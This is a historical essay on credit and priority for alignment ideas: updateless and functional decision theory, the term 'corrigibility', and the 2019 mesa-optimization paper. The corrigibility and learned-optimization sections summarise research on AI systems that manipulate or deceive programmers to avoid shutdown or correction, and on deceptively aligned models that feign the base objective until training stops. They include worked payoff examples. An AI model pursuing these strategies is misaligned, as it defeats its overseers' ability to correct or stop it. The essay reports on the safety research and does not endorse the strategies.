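Later summaries usually omit Nesov. The wiki entry credits updateless decision theory to Dai alone and describes it as a response to some of Yudkowsky's writing. Nesov certainly supplied the problem that best distinguishes the two theories, and Yudkowsky's wording suggests that Nesov may also have contributed to the solution, perhaps in discussion. A reader who starts from the wiki entry would have no reason to look into whether he did.

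Dai acknowledged the forum's ideas in general terms, so the specific ones he drew on are hard to identify. His own work on the subject began before 2009. *Timeline of decision theory*, which Issa Rice began compiling, lists a message that Dai sent to a mailing list on 29 March 2006 and later called a "proto-UDT", and a possible forerunner from January 1999. So Dai brought years of his own thinking to a problem that Yudkowsky had made prominent, while knowing only part of Yudkowsky's answer. His discovery wasn't strictly independent, because he had read the hints, but he can't have copied the theory, because he was still trying to guess its central idea.

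The order of publication is a poor guide to who had the shared idea first. Dai published his point about logically equivalent programs on 13 August, six days before Yudkowsky published his calculator example. But Yudkowsky says he had been using his theory as unstated background in earlier posts on free will, and one of those he names, *Timeless Control*, dates from June 2008. He admits that he did not mention the theory in that post. He left it out deliberately, so a reader in 2008 could hardly have cited him for it.

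Others had come close before either of them. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai later said that a 2002 mailing-list message by Hal Finney came near to some of the ideas behind timeless decision theory. In May 2007 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran blogged about conversations with Joshua Von Korff, who had devised a procedure that gave the verdicts Yudkowsky wanted. It took one box in Newcomb's problem and passed a test much like the one with the gum. Von Korff might not appear in the history without Easwaran's post, and it's unclear from the post when he thought of the procedure or whether he ever wrote it up.

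### How much a description must contain

The argument about publication resumed in December 2009, in the comments on a call for visiting fellows at MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky said he had explained the theory well enough for Dai and some others to understand it. He thought any philosophically competent person who had read the books he cited could reconstruct it from his August post.

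Dai disagreed, although Yudkowsky had cited him as an example of a reader who understood the theory. Dai grasped it intuitively and had got research ideas from it, but he could not use the description to look for mistakes. He proposed a stricter standard for scientific publication: if an idea has a flaw, "a reader would be able to find it from the description".

He argues that if the theory is wrong, somebody who tries to rebuild it will get stuck, unless they make the same mistake as its inventor. They can't tell whether the fault is in the theory or in their reconstruction, and they can't convince the inventor that it is in the theory. Most people would give up, or would never start. The inventor hears no objections and may take the silence as a good sign.

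Yudkowsky answered that he already knew of a couple of flaws, one of which Dai had solved, and that his post should take a reader as far as he had got. He had written the central rule as an equation, but it contained a black box that he hadn't finished formalising. The rest relied on causal networks, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl had already described in detail. Yudkowsky had amended them to handle logical uncertainty, but he could explain the amendment only informally. He could have attached Greek symbols to his key concepts to look impressive. He thought causal decision theorists had done this and had failed to notice how much work they had left.

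This is a good defence against the charge of hiding something, since a vague theory in formal notation is worse than one whose author marks the vague parts. But it doesn't answer Dai, who wanted enough detail to tell a mistake in the theory from a mistake in his own reading of it, not formal notation. An unfinished black box can't provide that detail, even if the author labels it honestly.

A dispute in the comments on the August post shows the difficulty. One commenter claimed to have found a case where timeless decision theory loses to causal decision theory. In this case, you submit an AI to play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 5 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. The other AIs follow timeless decision theory, and they know which program you submitted but not whether they are playing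 against it.

Suppose you submit a causal AI, which always defects, and the other AIs are all timeless. Each timeless AI has an even chance of meeting yours or another timeless AI. If they cooperate, they average 2.5 points, because they get 5 when they meet each other and 0 when they meet yours. If one of them defects, they all do, and each gets 1. They therefore cooperate, and your AI gets 6 points. A timeless AI in its place would have cooperated and earned 5.

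Yudkowsky called this an interesting dilemma. He said he would defend his theory by arguing that the case fell outside the class of problems for which he had claimed the theory was consistent, since the other AIs were responding to how a program decides as well as to what it decides. That may be right, but the commenter had asked whether the example fell outside the class and had needed Yudkowsky to answer. The August post gave a reader enough detail to construct an apparent counterexample, which counts in Yudkowsky's favor, but not enough to be sure that the counterexample was real.

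Under Yudkowsky's standard, he earned credit for the theory in August 2009, when he published enough for an expert to rebuild it. This protects people who think faster than they write. It also risks giving them credit for other people's work, because whoever rebuilds a theory from a list of ingredients has to fill the gaps, and readers may later assume that the inventor had filled them. Under Dai's standard, people who finish a theory get credit for finishing it, but someone with an important insight and no patience for writing might get very little.

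It seems best to apply the standards to different contributions. An outline that others can build on is enough to credit someone with an idea. Crediting someone with a solution requires more, because readers have to be able to check that it solves the problem. Yudkowsky had called Newcomb's problem solved, so that claim has to meet the higher standard. Dai's own theory would fail a very strict version of his test, since its probability estimates come from a subroutine that nobody can build. But he specified the rest closely enough to find a mistake in it. In February 2010 he published a correction under which the agent chooses a response for every possible input together, as a single policy, instead of choosing each one separately. The fact that he found his own mistake is only weak evidence that readers could have found it, but he had at least given them a specific theory to examine.

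Another participant in the December exchange explained why readers might not finish the theory for its inventor. Verifying it would take years of study in related fields, and the commenter lacked the alliances needed to gain fair status for the work. The commenter suggested it would be more practical to earn money and donate it to have someone finish the theory. Whoever completes a theory that already has a name and a famous inventor may get little credit, which is another reason for the inventor to publish it in full.

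### The 2010 manuscript and the private mailing list

Yudkowsky's full account appeared in 2010 as a manuscript of more than a hundred pages. In it he defines the class of problems on which he claims success as those whose rules refer to nothing about the agent except what sort of choice it makes. Readers can check whether a problem belongs to this class without asking him. He also invites people to find flaws and says that a more general theory may eventually replace his. The manuscript comes much closer than the August post to what Dai had asked for.

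In a footnote, Yudkowsky cites Gary Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real* as one of several works that had already introduced other decision theories. His reference list has no entry for Dai or Nesov. The informality of their work can't be the whole explanation, because the list includes a blog post and a mailing-list message. A better explanation may be that the manuscript argues for his own theory, timeless decision theory, and he acknowledges that it leaves some problems unsolved. He had also already credited both men on LessWrong. Still, philosophers who first read about the theory in the manuscript would not learn from its references that someone had published a rival theory the year before.

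By then some of the discussion was private again. Drescher proposed a problem called "agent simulates predictor" on a closed mailing list about decision theory in April 2010, and Vladimir Slepnev published it on LessWrong in May 2011. Dai proposed a further version of his theory, UDT2, on the same list in 2011. Slepnev described the idea publicly in September 2013, and Dai did so in a comment in January 2014.

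By November 2016 someone else had suggested much the same thing on a MIRI forum. Dai replied that it seemed the obvious next step, that he had proposed something similar on the list in 2011, and that others had made similar proposals. He asserted priority modestly, without suggesting that anyone had taken the idea from him, and if the step was obvious, independent discovery is the most likely explanation. But only members of the list could look up the 2011 proposal, so outsiders had to rely on his later recollection for the date, as with Yudkowsky's missing message about paperclips.

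### A new name in 2017

In October 2017 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, released a paper on what they called functional decision theory. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, gave several reasons for the new name in a conversation that he posted as *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*. "Updateless decision theory" seemed less likely to catch on. It had also come to mean several different things over the years, and the more exact "UDT 1.1" was awkward to say. Some people also thought that Dai's theory combined a view about decisions with a view about anthropics, the study of how to reason from the fact of one's own existence. A separate name for the part about decisions would let them assess it on its own.

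Soares also said that the paper did not use Dai's name for the theory or cite him much partly because Dai disagreed with its approach to comparing an agent's options. To compare them, an agent has to consider what would follow if its program returned an output that it does not in fact return. The paper emphasises doing this with causal graphs, by changing the output at one point in the graph and tracing the effects. Dai preferred something closer to evidential reasoning, in which the agent supposes that the program returns a given output and asks what else is then likely to be true. Soares recalled that this disagreement was also a reason why Dai declined to be a co-author.

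The wiki entry gives much the same account, and adds that Yudkowsky and Soares had wanted Dai to agree that the paper fairly expressed the spirit of his theory. The two accounts may not be independent, because Abram Demski, who made the entry's most recent edit, also took part in the conversation that Bensinger posted. Both come from people close to MIRI, and neither quotes Dai. But both describe people offering Dai credit and Dai declining some of it, and neither suggests a grievance.

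Dai was right to refuse authorship of a paper whose approach he rejected, and it made sense not to use his label for a theory he might not recognise. His disagreement is a weaker reason for citing him less. Citations show where an idea came from, and someone can be the source of an idea while disliking what others have done with it. Stating that Dai proposed the updateless approach but did not endorse this version of it would have credited him without claiming his support.

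The new term "functional decision theory" also made the history harder to follow, because people at MIRI disagreed on what it covered. Bensinger thought it covered the family of theories similar to Dai's but not the original timeless theory. Demski said that it might or might not be updateless, and that the version that updates is basically timeless decision theory. Scott Garrabrant, another MIRI researcher, considered the paper mainly an argument that an agent should identify with its algorithm and not with one physical copy of itself.

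| | Timeless | Updateless | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | Yudkowsky | Dai, or Nesov and Dai in Yudkowsky's 2009 wording | Yudkowsky and Soares, as an umbrella term |
| Main public texts | August 2009 post, 2010 manuscript | August 2009 post, February 2010 correction | 2017 paper |
| Does the agent update before choosing? | Yes | No | Demski allows either, Bensinger says the intention was no |
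| Does it pay in counterfactual mugging? | No | Yes | Yes, in the updateless version |
| Closer in style to | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory | Causal decision theory, though Soares says the formal definition leaves room for both |

The name "functional decision theory" is correctly credited to the 2017 paper. The idea that an agent determines the output of its computation was already public in 2009, as was the updateless idea that leads an agent to pay Omega, so anyone crediting the ideas has to cite the earlier posts as well.

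### Dating a text without publishing it

Yudkowsky could have used a hash commitment to record what he had worked out by early 2009 without explaining it to anyone. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code of fixed length, which is 64 characters for the commonly used SHA-256. The same text always produces the same code, but changing even a comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the code, or to find two texts with the same code.

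An author would use it as follows:

1. Write down the idea in a file.
2. Generate a long random string and add it to the end of the text.
3. Run the hash function on the combined text and publish the resulting code somewhere with a date that the author can't alter.
4. Keep exact copies of the text and the random string.
5. When ready, publish both. Anyone can then run the same function and check that the result matches the code published earlier.

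The random string prevents a rival from guessing the text. Suppose the text were one sentence saying that a decision is the output of an abstract computation. A rival who suspected something similar could write ten million likely sentences, hash them all and look for a match. A computer that calculates a billion hashes a second would finish in a hundredth of a second. If the author adds 32 random characters from the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f, the rival must also guess the string, which has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values. Trying them all with even one candidate sentence would take the same computer about 10<sup>22</sup> years. The string matters less for a long manuscript, because the rival would need to guess every word and punctuation mark, but it is easy to add.

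If the codes match, the text existed by the date the first code was published, and in practice the author usually had it by then. Had Yudkowsky published a code in April 2009 and the matching notes in August, readers could have seen exactly how much of the theory he had before Dai's post, without relying on his account of what lay behind his earlier writing. Dai could have dated his own ideas in the same way. If each man had published a code for his text before the other published his ideas, neither could have taken the text's contents from the other's publication, though they might still have talked.

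A match doesn't show that the idea was new, since the author might have committed to a colleague's draft or to an argument he had heard. Nor does it show that the idea was correct, or that someone who later published the same thing copied it. Copying from the commitment itself is practically impossible, because nobody can read the idea in the code. An author can also cheat by committing to ten incompatible answers and revealing only the one that turns out to be right. Readers can guard against this by asking authors to announce their commitments in one place and eventually open all of them.

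A commitment would not have satisfied anyone in the arguments of 2009. It might have supported Yudkowsky's claim to priority, but Dai could not have used 64 characters to reconstruct the theory or look for its flaws, and he would have had the same reason to publish his own. Commitments are most useful to people with a good reason to wait, such as researchers who think an idea is dangerous to share but want to be able to show later when they wrote it down.

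## Corrigibility: one person's concept, another's word

Corrigibility is the property of an AI that cooperates when people try to correct it or switch it off. In 2014 Yudkowsky had the concept but no name for it. Robert Miles, who later became known for his videos about AI safety, suggested the word in a Facebook comment. Seven years later Yudkowsky mistakenly remembered coining it himself. The origin of the word could be looked up, unlike the origin of the paperclip maximizer, and the people concerned agreed on it within one comment thread.

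### What the concept requires

*Corrigibility* (2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it goes along with changes that its creators consider corrections, even though rational agents by default have reasons to resist them. Soares and Fallenstein wrote the paper with Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford.

An agent may resist being given a new goal because, like the paperclip maximizer, it judges any new goal by the one it already has. Soares and colleagues add that it may resist, perhaps by deceiving its programmers, even if it understands that they meant to give it the new goal all along.

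A corrigible agent must at least tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably help with them. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage, and any new agents it creates must be corrigible too. Soares and colleagues doubt that programmers can get all this by adding penalties for deception, an approach they compare to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. An agent that still gains from misleading people would look for ways to do it that the programmers' definition doesn't cover.

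Most of the paper is about a small version of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The programmers have one utility function for normal operation, U<sub>N</sub>, and another that rewards shutting down, U<sub>S</sub>. The obvious design applies U<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses the button and U<sub>S</sub> if somebody does, but this can give the agent a reason to manipulate the programmers. Suppose normal work is worth 10, shutting down after a press is worth 2, and there is an even chance of a press. An agent that leaves the button alone expects 6. If it can give up one unit of work to trick the programmers into never pressing the button, it gets 9, so it tricks them. If shutting down is worth 20 instead, the agent expects 15 from leaving the button alone and 20 from provoking the programmers into pressing it, so it provokes them.

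The paper examines a repair based on a technique of Armstrong's called utility indifference. For each first action a, the designers add a correction to U<sub>S</sub>:

f(a) = E[U<sub>N</sub> | no press; a] − E[U<sub>S</sub> | press; a],

where E means the expected value. The agent now expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, so it will not pay anything to change the chance of a press. Unfortunately, it also won't pay anything to make sure that the machinery it builds obeys a shutdown command.

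The agent can even gain by pressing the button itself, because it values each action as though nobody will press the button. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. If the agent first builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the agent values that plan at 10. Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their requirements.

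This analysis is a separate contribution from having the concept or naming it. Part of it also predates the name, since Armstrong published on utility indifference in 2010.

### A name from a Facebook comment

Yudkowsky planned to describe open problems in the field quickly, "maybe on Facebook for the first draft", according to *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, a record of a discussion between MIRI and the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. In May 2014 he asked on Facebook for help naming a concept. Miles replied that he had given it some thought and would call it "Corrigible Reasoning", taking corrigible to mean "capable of being corrected, rectified, or reformed". He would call AIs that failed the test "Incorrigible".

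Miles applied an existing English word, "corrigible", to AI. His phrase was "corrigible reasoning", and it is unclear who first used the noun "corrigibility" for AI.

MIRI released the paper about five months later, on 18 October 2014. The announcement, *New paper* (2014), introduces "a new problem area in Friendly AI research we call corrigibility". Neither the announcement nor the version of the paper on MIRI's website mentions Miles. Soares and colleagues write "We call an AI system 'corrigible'" and give no source for the word. Authors often introduce technical terms this way without meaning to claim to have coined them, but a reader with no other information would assume that the word came from one of the paper's four authors.

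The same authors were careful to credit other people's terms, attributing "goal-content integrity" to Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, and "treacherous turn" and "perverse instantiation" to Bostrom. They probably cited sources for these terms but not the Facebook comment because the terms came from works they could put in a reference list. The paper has seven footnotes, and one more would have been enough to credit Miles.

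His suggestion is still recognisable in the text. Soares and colleagues use "corrigible reasoning" several times and, like him, call the opposite behaviour "incorrigible". The word almost certainly came from the thread, since Yudkowsky had asked the question there and then co-wrote the paper.

### The correction of 2021

In 2021 Koen Holtman, who had written a mathematical paper on corrigibility two years earlier, published an Alignment Forum guide to the term's various meanings. The guide originally described corrigibility as a technical term "coined by Robert Miles" and introduced in the 2015 paper.

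Yudkowsky asked in the comments why Holtman thought so. He remembered coining the term himself after some brainstorming, possibly at a MIRI workshop, though he warned that his memory of his own life could be "worryingly fallible". He wrote that he usually avoided such corrections because it would look bad for the field if people traced every concept he had invented back to him. But he thought people should avoid outright errors, if this was one.

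Another reader was "94% confident" that the name came from a Facebook thread in which Miles had suggested it after Yudkowsky asked for help. The reader had trouble finding the thread, but pointed out in the meantime that Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had credited Miles in 2017. Holtman later explained that Christiano's post was his main source for the claim, so the two were not independent sources. The reader's own memory was separate evidence, though memory can be wrong.

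Someone then posted a link to the Facebook comment, with Miles's words and the month. Yudkowsky thanked them and agreed that Miles had invented the word. He added that in a case like this it seemed worth distinguishing between inventing the concept and brainstorming its name, and he suggested a new sentence for Holtman's post. Someone replied, agreeing that the two were different and that both were important. Holtman then edited the post, using Yudkowsky's wording, and thanked everyone.

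Yudkowsky's mistake is easy to understand. He had asked for names, adopted one and helped write the paper that made it known, so by 2021 the word may well have felt like his own. He also remembered the brainstorming correctly. But this is a documented case of him misremembering who came up with something, and that is a reason for some caution about his recollection of the paperclip maximizer.

The post has no note that the attribution changed, and Holtman's original sentence survives because Yudkowsky quoted it when he proposed the replacement. This hardly matters to someone reading the post now, but anyone who had copied the earlier sentence into their own work would have had to return and read the comments to learn of the change. A dated note giving the old wording and the reason for the change would have helped them and taken almost no effort.

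### What each wording leads a reader to believe

Paul Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017), a blog post with the same title as the paper, had already separated the concept from the name. Holtman's two versions and Christiano's give noticeably different histories:

| Wording | Source of the concept | Source of the name | What a reader may wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtman's first version: "coined by Robert Miles" | Not stated | Miles | Miles also thought of the concept |
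| Holtman's corrected version: "a name suggested by Robert Miles to denote concepts previously discussed at MIRI" | Unnamed people at MIRI | Miles | Nobody in particular contributed the concept |
| Christiano: "introduced in the context of AI by Eliezer and named by Robert Miles" | Yudkowsky | Miles | Yudkowsky developed the concept alone |

Holtman's first version was arguably true, since it was only about the term. It was misleading because people who coin a technical term have usually also thought of the concept, and the sentence named nobody else who might have. Christiano had covered the origins of both the term and the concept, and had begun with "I believe". Holtman kept the part about Miles but dropped the part about Yudkowsky and the "I believe". A writer could easily make either cut to save space, but the result was a firmer claim than Christiano's.

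If Miles hadn't suggested the word "corrigibility", MIRI would presumably have published much the same paper under a different title. His contribution was still useful, because a name that people can understand and remember makes a problem much easier to discuss. But it doesn't make him the source of the arguments that people now discuss under that name.

A commenter thought Christiano's wording was clearer and more accurate than Holtman's original. It is clearer, because it names a person for each contribution. The corrected version may be safer in how it credits the concept, because four people wrote the 2015 paper and it has no contribution statement. Yudkowsky also could have proposed a sentence crediting the concept to himself, but he credited discussions at MIRI. The corrected sentence still says that the term reached the field in the 2015 paper, although MIRI had released that paper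 in October 2014.

The word also no longer refers to a single concept. Christiano says he is using it "in the broadest possible sense". He wants an AI that helps him find out whether he built the right AI, correct any mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and keep control of his resources. His agent turns off when its overseer presses the shutdown button because that is what the overseer prefers, and it doesn't need carefully balanced incentives like Armstrong's. He also argues that a sufficiently corrigible agent will tend to become more corrigible over time, a claim that is not in the 2015 paper.

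Holtman noticed that none of Christiano's requirements resembled the paper's requirements for a shutdown button. He had largely stopped using the word "corrigibility" in his own technical papers because its meaning varied so much. Decision theory had the opposite problem, with several names for one family of ideas. Citing the 2015 paper for Christiano's broader idea credits the paper's authors with something he added, and crediting Miles with the name doesn't help to resolve this.

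### Why the people involved could settle it

The most important reason is that Miles had made his suggestion in writing. If he had made it aloud at a workshop, which is where Yudkowsky thought the word might have come from, people would have had only memories to compare. Many readers would then have believed Yudkowsky, who was an author of the paper. The written record could still have been lost, since Facebook users can delete their posts and comments, but someone copied the key passage into the Alignment Forum discussion.

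It also helped that the right people were reading. Yudkowsky could say whether the comment had changed his mind, Holtman could change the sentence, and at least one reader remembered the thread well enough to know it was worth searching for. If Holtman had made the claim in a printed book, Yudkowsky might never have seen it, and Holtman could not have corrected the copies already sold.

Finally, the two claims were compatible once people separated the concept from the name. Yudkowsky could agree that Miles supplied the word without giving up any claim to the concept, which probably made it easier to agree. With the paperclip maximizer, Yudkowsky and Bostrom are candidates for the same contribution, so separating the contributions doesn't settle who made it first.

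The Facebook comment is much better evidence about the name than about the concept. The 2021 discussion reproduces Miles's answer but not Yudkowsky's request, so it doesn't show how Yudkowsky described the concept in May 2014 or whether he mentioned anyone else who had worked on it. Nobody has disputed MIRI's claim to the concept, but dividing the credit among the people there would require evidence from before the paper. The wording of Yudkowsky's request would be a good place to start.

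## Learned optimization: from earlier discussion to a five-author paper

Soares and colleagues looked for a goal that would make an AI accept correction. Even if someone found one, training a system on it could produce a system with a different goal. Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik, Joar Skalse and Scott Garrabrant raise this problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), a theoretical paper on models that acquire their own goals in training. Yudkowsky had already described the basic worry under another name, and the paper cites him. Nobody seems to have disputed the credit. The five authors' main achievement was to turn scattered discussion into a text that other people could use, though many readers now cite it under only one author's name.

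### How training can produce a second optimizer

To train a machine learning model, engineers choose an objective, such as winning a game, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model scores well. Hubinger and colleagues call the learning algorithm the base optimizer and its objective the base objective. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, but the person who designed it was one.

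The learning algorithm may find a model that is itself an optimizer, for instance a chess player that has learned to compare possible moves before choosing one. The authors call this a mesa-optimizer, and they call the objective that guides its search the mesa-objective. They relate the two levels as follows:

θ* = arg max<sub>θ</sub> E[O<sub>base</sub>(π<sub>θ</sub>)], where π<sub>θ</sub> = arg max<sub>π</sub> E[O<sub>mesa</sub>(π | θ)].

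Here θ stands for the parameters, π for a way of behaving and E for the expected value. The model behaves in whatever way scores best on its own objective, the mesa-objective O<sub>mesa</sub>. Training picks the parameters that make the model's behaviour score best on the base objective, O<sub>base</sub>. Training therefore affects the mesa-objective only through behaviour, and it gives the same score to two models with different objectives that behave alike.

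An agent might learn to find doors in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, the agent may navigate competently to the red objects. The inner alignment problem is how to make the mesa-objective match the base objective. Yudkowsky says he meant the paperclip maximizer as a failure of inner alignment.

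"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes deceptive alignment as one of the most dangerous possibilities. A deceptively aligned model knows what training rewards and acts accordingly, but only so that training will not change its own objective. In the paper's example, an agent on a three-by-three grid runs for five episodes. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its mesa-objective is to reach corner B as often as possible, and the learning algorithm can change that objective only after the first and second episodes. If the agent goes to B at once, the algorithm changes its objective, and it reaches B only that one time. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. With D episodes left after training, pretending gives D visits to B instead of one, so it is the better strategy whenever D is more than one.

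This requires three things. The agent must care about what happens after the next change to its parameters, since otherwise it would go straight to B. It must have some idea of what training selects for. It must also expect the threat of modification to end, because otherwise it would gain nothing by waiting.

### What people had already written

The earliest related text in the LessWrong Wiki entry *Optimization daemons* is a message Wei Dai sent to the SL4 mailing list on 31 December 2003, with the subject line "'friendly' humans?" The entry describes the message only as a similar idea.

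The closest predecessor is *Optimization daemons*, an article on Arbital, a website that hosted explanations of mathematics and AI alignment. The LessWrong entry dates it "probably in 2016", while the 2019 paper's bibliography credits it to Yudkowsky without a date. According to the article, heavily optimizing a system can turn it into an optimizer. For example, natural selection optimized DNA for reproduction and produced brains, whose goals at first matched reproduction well. Then people began to share ideas, their abilities grew rapidly, and their goals no longer reliably matched reproduction. In the article's terms, this makes humans "daemons" of natural selection.

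The article goes on to imagine an artificial general intelligence, an AI with broadly human abilities or better, that works hard at optimizing one of its internal systems. A daemon inside that system takes over and maximises something that used to correlate with the amount of available computer memory. Arbital lists four safeguards and recommends having at least one of them wherever any optimization takes place:

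1. The optimization is known to be too weak to create daemons.
2. The system is too limited to contain one, however hard anything optimizes it.
3. The AI understands the problem well enough to avoid creating daemons.
4. The AI creates only subagents that share all its goals and safety properties.

Other people took up the word "daemon". Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, published two posts in February 2017, "Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?" and "Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system". In 2018 Christiano asked whether minimal circuits, the smallest networks of logic gates that can do a given task, are free of daemons. In 2016 he had written about the universal prior, a theoretical method that favours hypotheses that short programs can generate. Hubinger and colleagues cite that text in suggesting that a search for the shortest program that solves a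 task could plausibly find an optimizer.

Part of the idea of deceptive alignment had also appeared in print. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes "influence-seeking systems" that eventually fail together and cause an irreversible catastrophe. *Risks from Learned Optimization* treats these systems as deceptively aligned mesa-optimizers under another name.

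| Point | Earlier text | What the 2019 paper adds |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizing a system can produce a second optimizer with a different goal | Yudkowsky, probably 2016 | A definition of "optimizer" based on internal search, and the terms "mesa-optimizer" and "mesa-objective" |
| The two goals may agree until circumstances change | Yudkowsky, on brains and reproduction | "Pseudo-alignment", with a classification of its causes |
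| Some systems are too limited to contain such an optimizer | Yudkowsky, on small networks without loops | Separate discussions of a model's size, memory and bias towards simplicity |
| The smallest circuit for a task might contain one | Christiano, 2018, as an open question | A conjecture that no minimal circuit can be a mesa-optimizer |
| An AI may behave well until it can safely stop | Bostrom, 2014, and Christiano, 2019 | "Deceptive alignment", with three necessary conditions |

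### The arguments that the paper contributes

The Arbital article says little about which kinds of training would produce a second optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues spend much of their paper on this question, and one of their answers is a small model of how training divides its effort. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining candidates. The base optimizer has P bits to spend. It can use f(x) of them to build a model that does x bits of searching of its own whenever it meets a new situation. It spends the rest on tuning the model's fixed habits, and divides them among N kinds of situation that all need different responses. Each situation then receives

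(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. Suppose that P is 100 and that each bit of search costs ten bits to build, figures invented here for illustration. With two kinds of situation, tuning alone gives 50 bits for each, while spending everything on search gives only 10. With fifty kinds, tuning gives 2 bits for each and search still gives 10. The more varied the environment, the more training should favour a model that searches for itself. The authors call this a toy model and admit that many of its assumptions are questionable, but it gives critics something definite to question.

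"Risks from Learned Optimization" also classifies the ways in which a model with the wrong objective can still do well in training. A cleaning robot whose objective is to sweep dusty floors as often as possible will appear to do an excellent job until it learns that it can tip the dust back out and start again. Another robot's objective is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence. It cleans well only because its model of the world wrongly treats the dirt it removes as destroyed, and it will stop cleaning when that error is corrected. The Arbital article has no comparable classification.

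The paper contains no experiments. The authors chose theory because they expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019 and thought it would be hard to tell whether a given model was a mesa-optimizer. Other people had already noticed and stated the problem. The authors mostly named the ideas, made them more precise and brought them to a wide readership, leaving testing for later.

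### What the authors say about their sources

Hubinger and his co-authors claim to have invented the word "mesa-optimization" ("a neologism we introduce in this paper"), but not to have discovered the problem. In the opening post of the forum version, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, they say they believe theirs is "the most thorough analysis of these questions that has been conducted to date". This implies that other people had already considered the questions.

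Earlier writers had often described the problem in terms of daemons. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call this framework "potentially misleading" and say they want to replace it. They object that the term came out of discussions about humans and evolution, and so makes the problem sound too human. The footnote doesn't name Yudkowsky, so readers must look up the reference to learn that the framework is his. Hubinger and colleagues also use the comparison with evolution, though they warn that it would not survive intense scrutiny.

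Elsewhere they give itemised credit for quite small things:

- They thank Christiano in a footnote for distinguishing two ways in which a model can absorb the base objective. Training can build it into the model's own goal, or the model can merely learn about it as a fact.
- For the prefix "mesa", which they explain as the Greek opposite of "meta", they cite an article by Joe Cheal called *What is the opposite of meta?*
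- They describe inner misalignment as a kind of "reward-result gap", a term they take from a 2018 paper by Jan Leike, David Krueger and others.
- They relate deceptive alignment to "adversarial Goodhart", a concept from a 2018 paper by David Manheim and Garrabrant. It covers cases where an agent with different goals makes a regulator's chosen measure stop tracking what the regulator wants.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced ML Systems* cites a text by van Merwijk, *Development of AI agents as a principal-agent problem*, as the source for the pair of equations. Readers in June 2019 could not consult that text, which MIRI's page for the paper lists as "Forthcoming in 2019". The reference still connects van Merwijk, one of the paper's authors, with a specific part of the work, which the authorship note does not do for anyone.

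Neither Dai's message of 2003 nor Taylor's two posts appear in that bibliography. Dai's message was more than fifteen years old and on a different site, so the authors could easily have missed it. Taylor's posts were recent and came from the institute that supported the paper. But Taylor asked about daemons inside ideal or maximally efficient agents, while the authors mostly assume that the base optimizer is an ordinary algorithm rather than an intelligent agent. They may have thought the posts were about a different problem.

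### From private drafts to publication

No participant seems to have published an account of how the paper began. *Risks from Learned Optimization* acknowledges MIRI's support, and some of its five authors were involved with MIRI by the summer of 2018. On 10 July that year, attendees of the MIRI Summer Fellows Program spent a day writing posts for the Alignment Forum. Ben Pace's collection, *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (2019), includes posts by Skalse and by Linda Linsefors, whom the paper thanks. In August, Hubinger and Linsefors attended a weekend workshop for interns from MIRI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, according to CHAI (2018). Neither source connects these events with the paper, so the events show only that some of the people involved had opportunities to meet.

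Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the repository that holds the paper's source files to 12 February 2019. The forum sequence, *Risks from Learned Optimization* by evhub (2019), is dated 31 May, 108 days later. By then, at least fourteen people outside the group had given feedback on drafts. The sequence is the earliest known public statement of the paper's ideas as a whole. If the repository was public from the start and already contained a draft, the first public statement could date from as early as 12 February, though few people would have come across it.

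Repositories of this kind normally record every change with its date and the name of the person who saved it, and anyone can read the history of a public one. This is much better than a Google Doc whose version history only the editors can open. However, the history would show only who typed a passage, which may not be the person who thought of it.

MIRI announced the paper on 7 June 2019, and the first page is dated 11 June. The current version keeps that date, although Hubinger and colleagues revised it as late as December 2021. A sentence in the current version may therefore have been written two years after the date at the top, which matters for establishing who had an idea first. At least one term changed between versions. On MIRI's page, Hubinger and colleagues define "algorithmic range" as the extent of the set of algorithms that the base optimizer can find, and in the revised paper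 they give "model capacity" almost the same definition. The main terms, including "deceptive alignment", are in both.

### Five authors and one surname

"Risks from Learned Optimization" marks Hubinger, van Merwijk, Mikulik and Skalse with an asterisk, which leads to the note "Alphabetical order. Equal contribution." Van Merwijk is alphabetized under M. Garrabrant is listed last, with a different symbol that leads to the list of people thanked. The forum version repeats that the other four contributed equally, but neither version explains what Garrabrant did.

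The fourteen people they thank by name include Christiano, Demski, Armstrong, Bensinger and Shulman. Apart from Christiano's footnote, the thanks don't specify what anyone contributed. The "Equal contribution" note indicates that the four should share credit equally, but not what each of them did. It would be the same if one had thought of deceptive alignment and another had written most of the text.

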